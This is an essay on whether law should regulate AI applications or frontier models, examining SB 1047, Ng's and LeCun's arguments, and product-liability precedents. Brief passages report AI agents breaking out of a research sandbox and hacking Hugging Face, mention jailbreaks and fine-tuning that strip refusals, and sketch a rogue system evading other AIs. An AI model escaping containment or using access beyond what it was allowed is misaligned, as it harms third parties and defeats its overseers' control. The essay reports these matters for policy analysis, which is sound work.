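# Regulating AI applications instead of general-purpose models: the argument against frontier AI bills

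## What separates a model from an application, and what is a frontier AI bill?

The applications argument is that governments should regulate what people use artificial intelligence (AI) for, such as diagnosing patients, screening job applicants or running scams, and should leave alone the training and release of general-purpose models. A general-purpose model is a trained AI system that can do many different tasks and that companies can use to build many products. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian bill. Opponents of bills before the US Congress were still making it in late 2026.

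A frontier AI bill, such as SB 1047, places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Whether those duties make sense depends a good deal on how a model becomes a product and who controls it along the way.

### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a general-purpose system's path from raw data to daily use. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first collects and cleans a huge body of examples, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the examples through the model for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it whenever it makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone who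 has a copy can run the model and alter it. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. The developer then adjusts it by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data, and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The same methods can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one kind of safeguard. Other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, operate outside the model's weights.

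A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer can then still watch for abuse, change the filters or close an account after release. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall those copies afterwards, and people can run them without the developer being able to monitor their use.

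Next, a company called the deployer builds a product with the model. It might design a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model, or fine-tune a model on X-ray images and sell the result to hospitals. The last person in the chain is the user, and most of the benefit or harm occurs only at this stage. One user can draft a letter to a patient with the same model that another uses to write malicious code.

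A law could attach at any of these steps, and it would bind different people each time.

| Step | Who controls it | Example of a duty a law could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Protect the weights from theft; write a safety plan before starting |
| Adjustment | Developer, and any customer who later fine-tunes the model | Test whether the model gives real help with weapons |
| Release | Developer | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
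| Building a product | Deployer | Show that a diagnostic tool is accurate enough for patients |
| Use | User, and also the developer if the model runs on its computers | Answer for fraud or hacking; compensate victims |

Training and releasing a model are usually called upstream activities, and everything later parties do with it is called downstream. People who argue for regulating applications want the law to apply downstream, whereas a frontier AI bill applies at least partly upstream.

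### Where the model stops and the product begins

The line is harder to draw than the table suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards for definitions. They found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model", and many of those 43 were vague or borrowed. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies exactly how those weights turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts.

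By this test, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a chatbot (the "system prompt") belong to the system, as does a database the chatbot looks things up in. A small set of extra weights that a customer trains and adds belongs to the model. Filters are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues count some trained filters as part of a model in one place but treat output filters as parts of the system elsewhere. This matters because filters are among the main safeguards, and a rule that covered only "the model" might miss them.

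European law makes much the same distinction. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission thinks AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, will usually count as systems for that reason.

An application is a product or service that uses a model for a particular purpose, which makes it narrower than a system. A medical diagnosis tool clearly qualifies. A general chatbot fits less well because, although it is a finished product with paying customers, its users choose the purpose with each prompt, much as they could with the model alone.

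It also shows that one firm can hold the roles of both developer and deployer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. OpenAI makes both. Under Recital 97, the European duties for models continue to apply to such a company in addition to the duties for systems.

A regulatory case that Sun and colleagues discuss shows why the roles matter. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order restricted the service, but OpenAI had already trained the model on the disputed data. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the earlier training.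 Because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, the regulator had only one company to deal with. If a separate firm had run the chatbot on OpenAI's model, an order against that firm would have applied to a company with no control over how OpenAI trained the model.

The other case concerned AlienChat, a Chinese subscription app that ran on another company's language model and produced sexually explicit conversations in bulk. Its two developers argued that the model already had this ability and that they had merely exposed it. A Shanghai court convicted them in September 2025. The court looked at how they had changed the system prompt, set the safety constraints and designed the conversations, and found them at fault rather than the maker of the underlying model.

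### Before harm and after it

A legislature must also decide when its rules apply. A prior duty requires a company to act before anything has gone wrong, for instance by testing a model or publishing a safety plan. Liability after harm makes the company pay for the damage or face a court penalty. It can still change behaviour beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

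This choice is separate from the one between models and applications. For example, a law can impose a duty on the seller of an application before any harm occurs, such as proving that a diagnostic tool is accurate before selling it. A law can also make model developers liable afterward by letting victims sue a developer whose model helped an attacker. Someone can therefore oppose safety tests for general-purpose models and still accept that their developers should sometimes pay damages.

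Economists have studied the trade-off for decades, in settings that have nothing to do with AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that tell for one tool or the other:

- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it
- whether they might escape a lawsuit altogether
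- what each tool costs to administer

If a company understands its technology better than any official does, that favours liability, since the official may write the wrong rule. But liability deters less when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, because it can't lose more than it has, and that favours duties imposed in advance. The developer of a very capable model might well fit both descriptions.

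Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by analysing negligence, the rule under which people pay only if they failed to take due care. They showed that under uncertainty negligence is inefficient on its own and that prior regulation can correct the inefficiency.

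Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers in the United States already face some liability under tort law, which covers civil wrongs and requires them to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. Without a more specific statute, each company judges for itself what care is reasonable, and a court may later disagree. On this reading, SB 1047 mostly spelled out in advance the steps needed to meet this existing standard, while also giving the state more power to enforce it.

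### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it several times. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The cut-off in operations, called a compute threshold, is a stand-in for capability, because nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but the developer knows roughly how much computing the training will use.

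This was a high bar in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, roughly estimates 1.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released by Anthropic that year. The first model above 10^26 in the group's data was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, after the bill had failed. But in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. From that date, a state agency was to reset the number of operations each year, while the dollar figure would only have risen with inflation.

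A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer with duties of its own only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Most businesses that adapt a model for their own customers would have fallen far below that threshold. The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies fine-tuned below the threshold. The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly drafted, because read literally it covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

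Everything in the bill turned on "critical harm", which meant harm of these kinds that a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it
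- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to what that software could do.

The first duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk from later modifications, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and let the attorney general see the full version.

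The developer also had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and shutting down every copy under its control. This duty didn't cover copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, because the developer didn't control them.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it beyond training and testing. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them.

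The attorney general was the main enforcer and could sue over violations, seeking damages or a court order. The largest penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a later one, 30 percent. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. The bill thus imposed duties on developers before any harm occurred and liability afterward, though the two sides disputed how much of other people's misuse a developer would be responsible for.

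The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it applied to models based on their size, without considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. Exactly a year later, he signed another frontier AI bill, SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

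## What do Ng, LeCun and their allies argue?

Andrew Ng helped start Google Brain, an AI research team at Google, and co-founded the online course company Coursera. He made the applications argument most fully in an essay for TIME in August 2024, just after the California Assembly passed SB 1047. He had given US senators much the same argument in December 2023 in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. There he also explained why he thought governments could regulate uses well, a point he mostly took for granted in the TIME essay.

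### The argument step by step

Together, the two texts give this argument:

1. A general-purpose technology such as AI has countless uses, and far more of them are good than bad. (Empirical)
2. Whether the technology does good or harm depends mainly on how someone uses it. (Empirical)
3. The developer of a model cannot control what other people later do with it. (Empirical)
4. Legal duties on developers therefore burden the good uses without stopping the bad ones. (An inference, but also an empirical prediction)
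5. Governments can judge particular uses, because people know what results they want from a medical device or a loan decision. (Partly empirical, partly a matter of values)

Conclusion: the law should regulate applications and leave the development and release of general-purpose models alone.

These premises could be true of some technologies but not others, and even if they were true of AI in 2024, they could be false of later models.

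Ng told the senators that asking what AI is good for is like asking what electricity is good for, and he listed uses ranging from tutoring and copyediting to detecting disease. Hardly anyone disputes that AI has countless uses, but this does little to settle the debate over frontier AI bills. Those bills are about a few uses that could each kill many people, such as an attack on a power grid, which would be just as serious however many good uses AI has.

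Ng wrote in TIME that applications are "almost always" where the benefit or harm comes in, and he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. This wording is more careful than his slogan because it allows for exceptions. SB 1047 covered only a short list of harms, which its supporters believed were exceptions.

The claim about control matters most. Its weak form is that a developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse its model. That is surely true, and as Ng pointed out, it is also true of pencils and computers. Its strong form is that a developer can do little to prevent misuse.

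Ng's best example for the strong form concerns fake product reviews, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had just banned. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng (2024) said he didn't know how a model could tell a real customer who wants help writing a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. In this case, and probably in much other fraud, the request and the result may be identical, and only the intention differs.

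The example is less convincing for requests that few people have an innocent reason to make. Ng seems to agree. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a later letter about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Ng (2026) wrote that the company's limits on hacking and bioweapons "seem well justified on safety grounds". If those limits are worth having, the developer has some control over later uses, at least while the model runs on the developer's computers.

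This weakens the next step, that duties on developers burden good uses without stopping bad ones. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) wrote that SB 1047 "would fail to make AI meaningfully safer" because it regulated the technology. He also argued in TIME that it would make AI less safe, since compliance costs would discourage open models, which academics study to find problems. But if developers can prevent some misuse, duties on them might prevent some too. The case for the duties then depends on how much harm they would prevent and how much they would burden good uses, which can't be determined from the premises alone.

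Ng gave the senators some easy examples to support the claim that governments can judge uses of AI: people want medical devices to be safe and lending software not to discriminate. He later praised the DEFIANCE Act, a bill the US Senate had passed unanimously, which would impose civil penalties for making or distributing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. He noted in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* that the bill would apply whether someone used an AI model or Microsoft Paint.

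His social media example is harder because he wanted rules that respect free speech and protect people from foreign disinformation, and people disagree about how to balance the two. Even agreement on the outcome may not be enough. Everyone wants to avoid a man-made pandemic, but regulators can't tell from that goal which application to inspect.

### Where each of them draws the line

Ng's allies accept most of this argument but put the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity in different places.

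Ng distinguishes technology from applications. In his Senate statement, he described an AI system that a company is still testing in its data centre as technology, "essentially a piece of math", which becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose. His examples of applications in *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) were a website that offers a chat service and a medical device that interacts with patients. He approved of the rules in the EU's draft AI Act for software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but objected to its reporting duties for companies that build foundation (general-purpose) models.

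Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, distinguishes research from products. In an online conversation with Ng in April 2023, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, LeCun said he fully supported regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research and development. He then said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development. By Ng's definition, the model itself would be technology, so the two men draw the line in different places, although Ng has described the distinction as one they share.

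LeCun still held this position in January 2026, when he gave evidence to a British parliamentary group on AI. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) quotes him as saying "Do not regulate research and development", but also reports him saying that regulation is needed wherever deployed AI may greatly affect people's rights.

By June LeCun was talking mainly about access to models. The US government had begun to require a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared this to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). He used the same comparison in a keynote at the United Nations, where he called fears about cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and warned that a handful of companies could come to control what people read (transcribed in Belshaw,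 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He didn't repeat the distinction between research and products in that speech. He argued against restricting access, which is narrower than opposing all duties on developers.

LeCun's explanation of recent accidents fits his focus on products better. Forlini (2026) asked him about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LeCun called the incidents preventable and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run such agents. In his view, the people who built and supervised the system around the model were at fault.

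LeCun was more open to rules when he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 as Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He also said that not every model can or should be open source. Developers can red-team a model before anyone builds a product on it, so a binding red-teaming standard could well regulate development. But LeCun was speaking for Meta, which he has since left, so his 2026 statements are probably a better guide to his own view.

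Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped devise the way developers now train and fine-tune language models, distinguishes between releasing a model and deploying it. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) defines release as making a model's weights and code available to others, and deployment as running a system that uses them. He argues that weights are only a list of numbers and cause no harm until someone connects them to something. He wanted SB 1047 to cover deployment but not release.

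Howard's main evidence is how easily people can change a released model. The Chinese model Qwen 2 followed the Communist Party's line on Taiwan and on the detention of Uyghurs. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the resulting model gave very different answers. He concludes that developers can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. He concedes that if the system is open source, someone else can remove its safeguards too, and that the law can prohibit this but not prevent it.

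In other ways Howard would regulate more than Ng. He counts internal use as deployment, so a company running a powerful model only for its own staff would still have duties. He would also keep a compute threshold, as long as it applied to the combined compute of all the models in a system.

Four cases show where the lines diverge. Some of the answers are inferences, because none of the three men has ruled on every case.

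| Case | Technology or application? (Ng) | Research or product? (LeCun) | Release or deployment? (Howard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model its developer is still testing | Technology | Research, or product development if the company plans to sell it | Deployment only if the developer connects it to other systems |
| Weights that anyone can download | Technology | Unclear | Release |
| A model that businesses reach through an API | Probably technology, since the customer chooses the purpose | Product | Deployment |
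| A public chatbot | Application | Product | Deployment |

Ng, LeCun and Howard would all let the law cover a public chatbot. Howard, and perhaps LeCun, would also accept a safety duty on models sold through an API, but Ng might well oppose it.

In a *Fortune* commentary on SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model". She therefore objected to holding the original developer liable along with the person who misused the model. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, but said she was "not anti-AI governance".

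The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms and did not require anyone to predict every use. He was right about the text, but a narrower version of Li's objection still holds, because a developer would have to foresee how other people might modify a model to cause one of those harms.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, stated the argument briefly at a meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland on 17 September 2026. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that AI is a technology and that lawmakers should regulate the products people make with it. He said that healthcare and transport already have their own rules, and that governments can add laws when a deployment "goes wrong".

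But Huang also wanted companies to test products strictly in sealed laboratories and to delay any that were not safe enough. He called this "good old-fashioned engineering". SB 1047 would have legally required developers of the largest models to do something very similar. If a model counts as a product, a legislator could agree with everything Huang said about testing and still vote for a frontier AI bill.

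### How much the argument rules out

"Regulate uses" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in what they would allow.

The strongest version of the argument is that the law should place no duties on models. Perault (2025) comes closest to this position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which he wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm whose investments give it an interest in light rules for start-ups. He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, and that Congress did not regulate the internet's underlying technical protocols. He wants governments to enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and to train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI. He argues that any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and that its benefits should outweigh its costs.

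A narrower version of the argument is that developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models. In an April 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard wrote that the creator of a model can no more rule out harmful use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He argued that if the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. Li's complaint about holding the original developer liable is similar, as is much of Ng's case against SB 1047.

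The premise about control supports this narrower conclusion much better than the strongest one. It seems unfair to make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. But a developer with no power over its customers can still test its model, publish a safety plan and protect the weights from theft. Much of SB 1047 required steps like these. Someone who accepts only the point about liability therefore has a reason to amend the bill, but not to reject every frontier AI bill.

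The weakest version of the argument is that governments should regulate uses first and place duties on models only where that leaves a gap. Ben Lorica, who writes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, takes roughly this view. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says his default is to apply existing laws to AI applications in each industry. But he is willing to consider a rule requiring developers to evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. He finds that idea "more practical, at least in principle" than a ban on self-improving AI, though he asks who would decide whether a model was safe enough. Supporters of a frontier AI bill can win the argument against this version by showing that laws on use would miss a serious danger.

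### What Ng would accept

In his Senate statement, Ng proposed that the duties on AI applications should grow with their risk, judged by what the product does and how many people it reaches. He argued that a chatbot company with 100 million users creates far more risk than a research project with 100 users. The US workplace safety agency already places stricter requirements on large employers than on small ones. Companies with many users can usually afford to comply, and a start-up would take on more duties only as it grew.

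Regulators could set a threshold by reach, meaning the number of users, instead of by compute, which Ng rejects as a measure of danger. Either threshold would spare small companies, but a compute threshold can apply before a model has any users. A reach threshold suits harms that add up across users, such as misleading health advice. It is poorly suited to a harm that one person could cause alone, because an attacker needs only one account and may choose a service with few customers.

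Ng also wanted a law requiring the largest platforms to share information with government agencies, academics and journalists. Congress was considering such a bill for social media, and he would have extended it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. He said YouTube tuned its recommendations for years to keep people watching, and even its own employees were not broadly aware that this was spreading hateful content. He worried that apps simulating a boyfriend or girlfriend might be manipulating users in ways nobody would discover without such a law. The duty would apply to widely used products before any harm was shown, and would presumably cover the most popular chatbots.

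Finally, Ng asked Congress to fund agencies to study catastrophic risks and estimate how likely they are. To show the method, he worked through a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity within a century. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue at less than 1 in 1,000. He then gave less than 1 in 100 for other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for the rogue system gaining the means to kill everyone. He multiplied the three:

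1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. It is valid only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, and a system clever enough to get past its rivals might well be better at the last step too. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs, and would be 1 in 1,000 if each step had a 1 in 10 chance. It mostly reflects Ng's own judgement about each step. He did not calculate a figure for bioweapons or cyberattacks.

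He has since become more worried about cyberattacks. In 2023 he told the senators that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders gain the advantage, although he acknowledged that a hostile state might outmatch a regional bank. Then Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than its predecessors at finding such flaws, and the White House issued an executive order on frontier models.

In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) still expected defenders to win in the long run. But he saw "a legitimate risk" that, in the meantime, attackers could find and exploit flaws that defenders had lacked the resources to find and patch. He supported the order's defensive measures and its framework for developers to share models with the government voluntarily. He continued to oppose "unreasonable types of liability" for misuse by others, and compared overregulation to states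 requiring hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for a living. He concluded that often "no regulation will be better than over-regulation."

The legitimate risk described in that letter comes from the capabilities of a general-purpose model, regardless of which product contains it. The sharing framework applies to the companies that train such models, so Ng has accepted a measure aimed at model developers, though a voluntary one.

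Ng's opposition to binding duties depends heavily on his low estimate of catastrophic risk. If that estimate were much higher, his case for leaving models alone might fail, though his case for laws on deepfakes, fake reviews and medical devices would still hold. In the April 2023 conversation he agreed with LeCun that governments should not regulate technology, except for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists in the 1970s were working with monkey viruses and might have released a new disease, so Ng thought the containment measures that came out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California were a good idea. He did not think AI needed similar treatment because he saw no realistic risk that it would escape. Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 he was still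 calling warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science". So Ng accepts that some technologies are dangerous enough to control before anyone makes a product from them, but he disagrees with supporters of frontier AI bills about whether AI is one of them.

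## Is a general-purpose model like an electric motor?

Ng (2024) gave the fullest version of his motor comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a newsletter letter written while SB 1047 was before the California legislature. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology, and that it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if a law made manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might stop some people from building guided bombs, but everyone else would lose their blenders and dialysis machines.

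In TIME he added that a computer manufacturer can't guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank, and a pencil manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech.

### What the comparison gets right

A blender's safety depends on its blades, lid and switch as well as its motor, so examining the motor alone can't show whether the blender is safe. Many AI products are similar. Whether a model is good enough to read X-rays at a hospital depends on which patients the hospital sees, how good its images are and whether a doctor checks the results. A developer could test the model for months without learning these things about the hospital.

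Ng is also right that his imaginary law would be bad. A manufacturer that had to pay for every misuse of its motors couldn't predict the cost or do much to reduce it, so it might well stop making them.

But this law is much harsher than the final text of SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a few very serious harms. Ng was writing about an earlier draft, which he thought might make developers liable whenever someone used their models to cause enough damage. The final bill was more like a law requiring manufacturers of the largest motors to test whether their products made guided bombs much easier to build.

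That law would be silly too, in this case because the tests would never find anything. So the comparison counts against the final bill only if models, like motors, make little difference to the worst harms.

### Where a model differs from a motor

Someone who wants to build a guided bomb needs a motor, explosives, a guidance system and a lot of expertise. The motor is the easiest of these to get, because shops everywhere sell them, so restricting motors would do almost nothing to prevent the bomb.

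Ng argued in his Senate statement that getting advice from a model isn't the hard part of making a biological weapon. ChatGPT can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, he wrote, but winning one remains very hard. Likewise, a would-be attacker with good advice would still have to do the laboratory work and spread the result. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. He also expected that drug companies would be able to create many cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could create a weapon, which would give an early warning.

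This view was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on models' capabilities, which change. The early warning may also be less reliable than Ng hoped, because a new drug has to be proven safe and effective in patients, which takes years, and a weapon doesn't have to meet that standard. His argument is weaker still for hacking, where finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it can be most of the work. A capable model can do both, and the attack requires no laboratory work.

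A motor is useless until someone builds a machine around it, whereas a person can get working code from a model with little more than a chat window. The pencil and the computer are better comparisons because people use both directly, but a pencil adds nothing to what the writer already knows. A computer is closer to a model, although before AI it could help a bank robber only if someone had already written the software he needed.

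A motor manufacturer can't design a motor to run in a blender but not in a bomb. Model developers can do something similar by training a model to refuse certain requests. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng replies that nobody knows how to make this reliable. People with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and users of closed models find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards. He was right about both, but these problems only show that developers can't guarantee safety. They don't show that safeguards make no difference.

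OpenAI used this kind of control in August 2026, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. As Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, this version restricts romantic conversations and has extra safeguards around self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI applies it automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 and to those its software estimates are under 18. Ng could fairly answer that ChatGPT is an application, and that another company's app running on the same model presumably wouldn't have these limits.

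The motor comparison fits open-weight models much better than closed ones. Once a developer has published the weights, it has about as little control over the model as a manufacturer has over a motor it has sold. This is slightly awkward for both sides, because supporters of frontier AI bills tend to worry most about open-weight models.

Finally, an AI agent can choose and carry out a series of steps, which a motor cannot do. According to Kahn, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment before they hacked Hugging Face. They needed tools and a network connection to do it, but they also needed the ability to choose and carry out the steps.

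### Components with their own rules

Ng told the senators that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors. The US Department of Energy does set minimum efficiency standards for many electric motors. These standards don't address the use of motors in bombs, so they hardly refute him, but they show when it makes sense to regulate a component. An inefficient motor wastes electricity in whatever machine it drives, so it is simpler to regulate the motor than to write a rule for every machine.

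Aircraft engines are a more important case, partly because Jensen Huang brought them up. Stanciuc reported that Huang, calling for proper testing of AI products, said a company might likewise find that an omelette, a car or an airplane engine was "not ready to be released". The engine is an odd example for someone who wants lawmakers to regulate products and not the technology inside them, because it is a component of an aircraft.

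US law also regulates aircraft engines separately from aircraft. Under *§ 33.1 Applicability* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a company that wants a type certificate, or official approval of an engine's design, must show that the engine meets standards written for engines. In one test the company fires a large bird into the front of the engine, at 200 knots if the engine is for an airplane. The regulator can certify an engine without proof that it meets the bird requirements, but only for aircraft in which no bird can strike it or get inside. So a test of the component helps determine which products may contain it.

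A law on models could work in a similar way, for example by letting a developer release a model that failed a hacking test only to vetted customers. But aircraft engines are much easier to test. An engine has one function, and engineers know a lot about how it fails, while nobody can list everything people will ask a model to do. Engine tests also check for malfunctions, such as failure after a bird strike, and not for misuse, such as hijacking. So they are a better precedent for testing whether an agent will stay inside its sandbox than for testing whether a model will help a terrorist.

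### Who pays when a component ends up in a harmful product?

US product liability law has a rule for almost exactly the problem Ng describes. A company that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable if someone else builds a dangerous product with it. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts that summarises the law for courts, set out this component-parts rule in 1997, with two exceptions. The supplier can be liable if:

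- the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm
- the supplier substantially participates in building the component into the product, this makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the rule in a case about a factory worker whose hand was crushed by a metal press made by Komatsu. The press had a light curtain on its front, an infrared beam that stops the machine when anything interrupts the beam. But the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the production line could run only with the curtain switched off. A federal court had found that the press itself wasn't unreasonably dangerous when it left Komatsu.

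Drowota (2001) wrote in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* that every court presented with the rule had accepted it. Without the rule, suppliers would have to hire experts to check all their customers' designs. Even giving a customer technical advice about a component doesn't by itself make the supplier liable.

Another case closely resembles Ng's guided bomb. In 1993 terrorists set off a bomb made partly from fertiliser under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the fertiliser manufacturers. It alleged that they could have made their ammonium nitrate impossible to detonate by adding another fertiliser, at little extra cost. An inventor had patented this method in 1968, and by 1985 anyone could use it for free.

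The Port Authority lost its case against the fertiliser manufacturers. In *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp*, Roth (1999) wrote for a federal appeals court that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the bombing, because their products weren't explosive until someone mixed them with other chemicals, and because the companies had no control over the products after selling them.

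A motor manufacturer would very probably win a similar case, so the law already prevents the disaster that Ng imagined, at least until a legislature changes it. Roth, writing for the court, explicitly left any wider duty to lawmakers. A second judge, Hoeveler, agreed with the result but warned that it rested largely on the manufacturers' inability to foresee the crime, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He thought that experience, and a failure to use available safeguards, might eventually create new duties.

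Under the same reasoning, if someone downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it to remove its refusals and used it in an attack, the developer could argue that the attacker had altered the product and that the developer no longer had any control over it. That argument would be harder to make if the attacker had used an unaltered model on the developer's own computers. The developer might also struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse if it had tested the model for exactly that. But the law has no settled rule on whether an ability to help attackers counts as a defect.

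A federal court in Florida has already applied the component-parts rule to a language model. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot in Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. She alleged that the app relied on a model first built at Google, and that the human-like way it talked was a defect.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a claim against Google as a component maker go ahead. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies' app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations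 were true.

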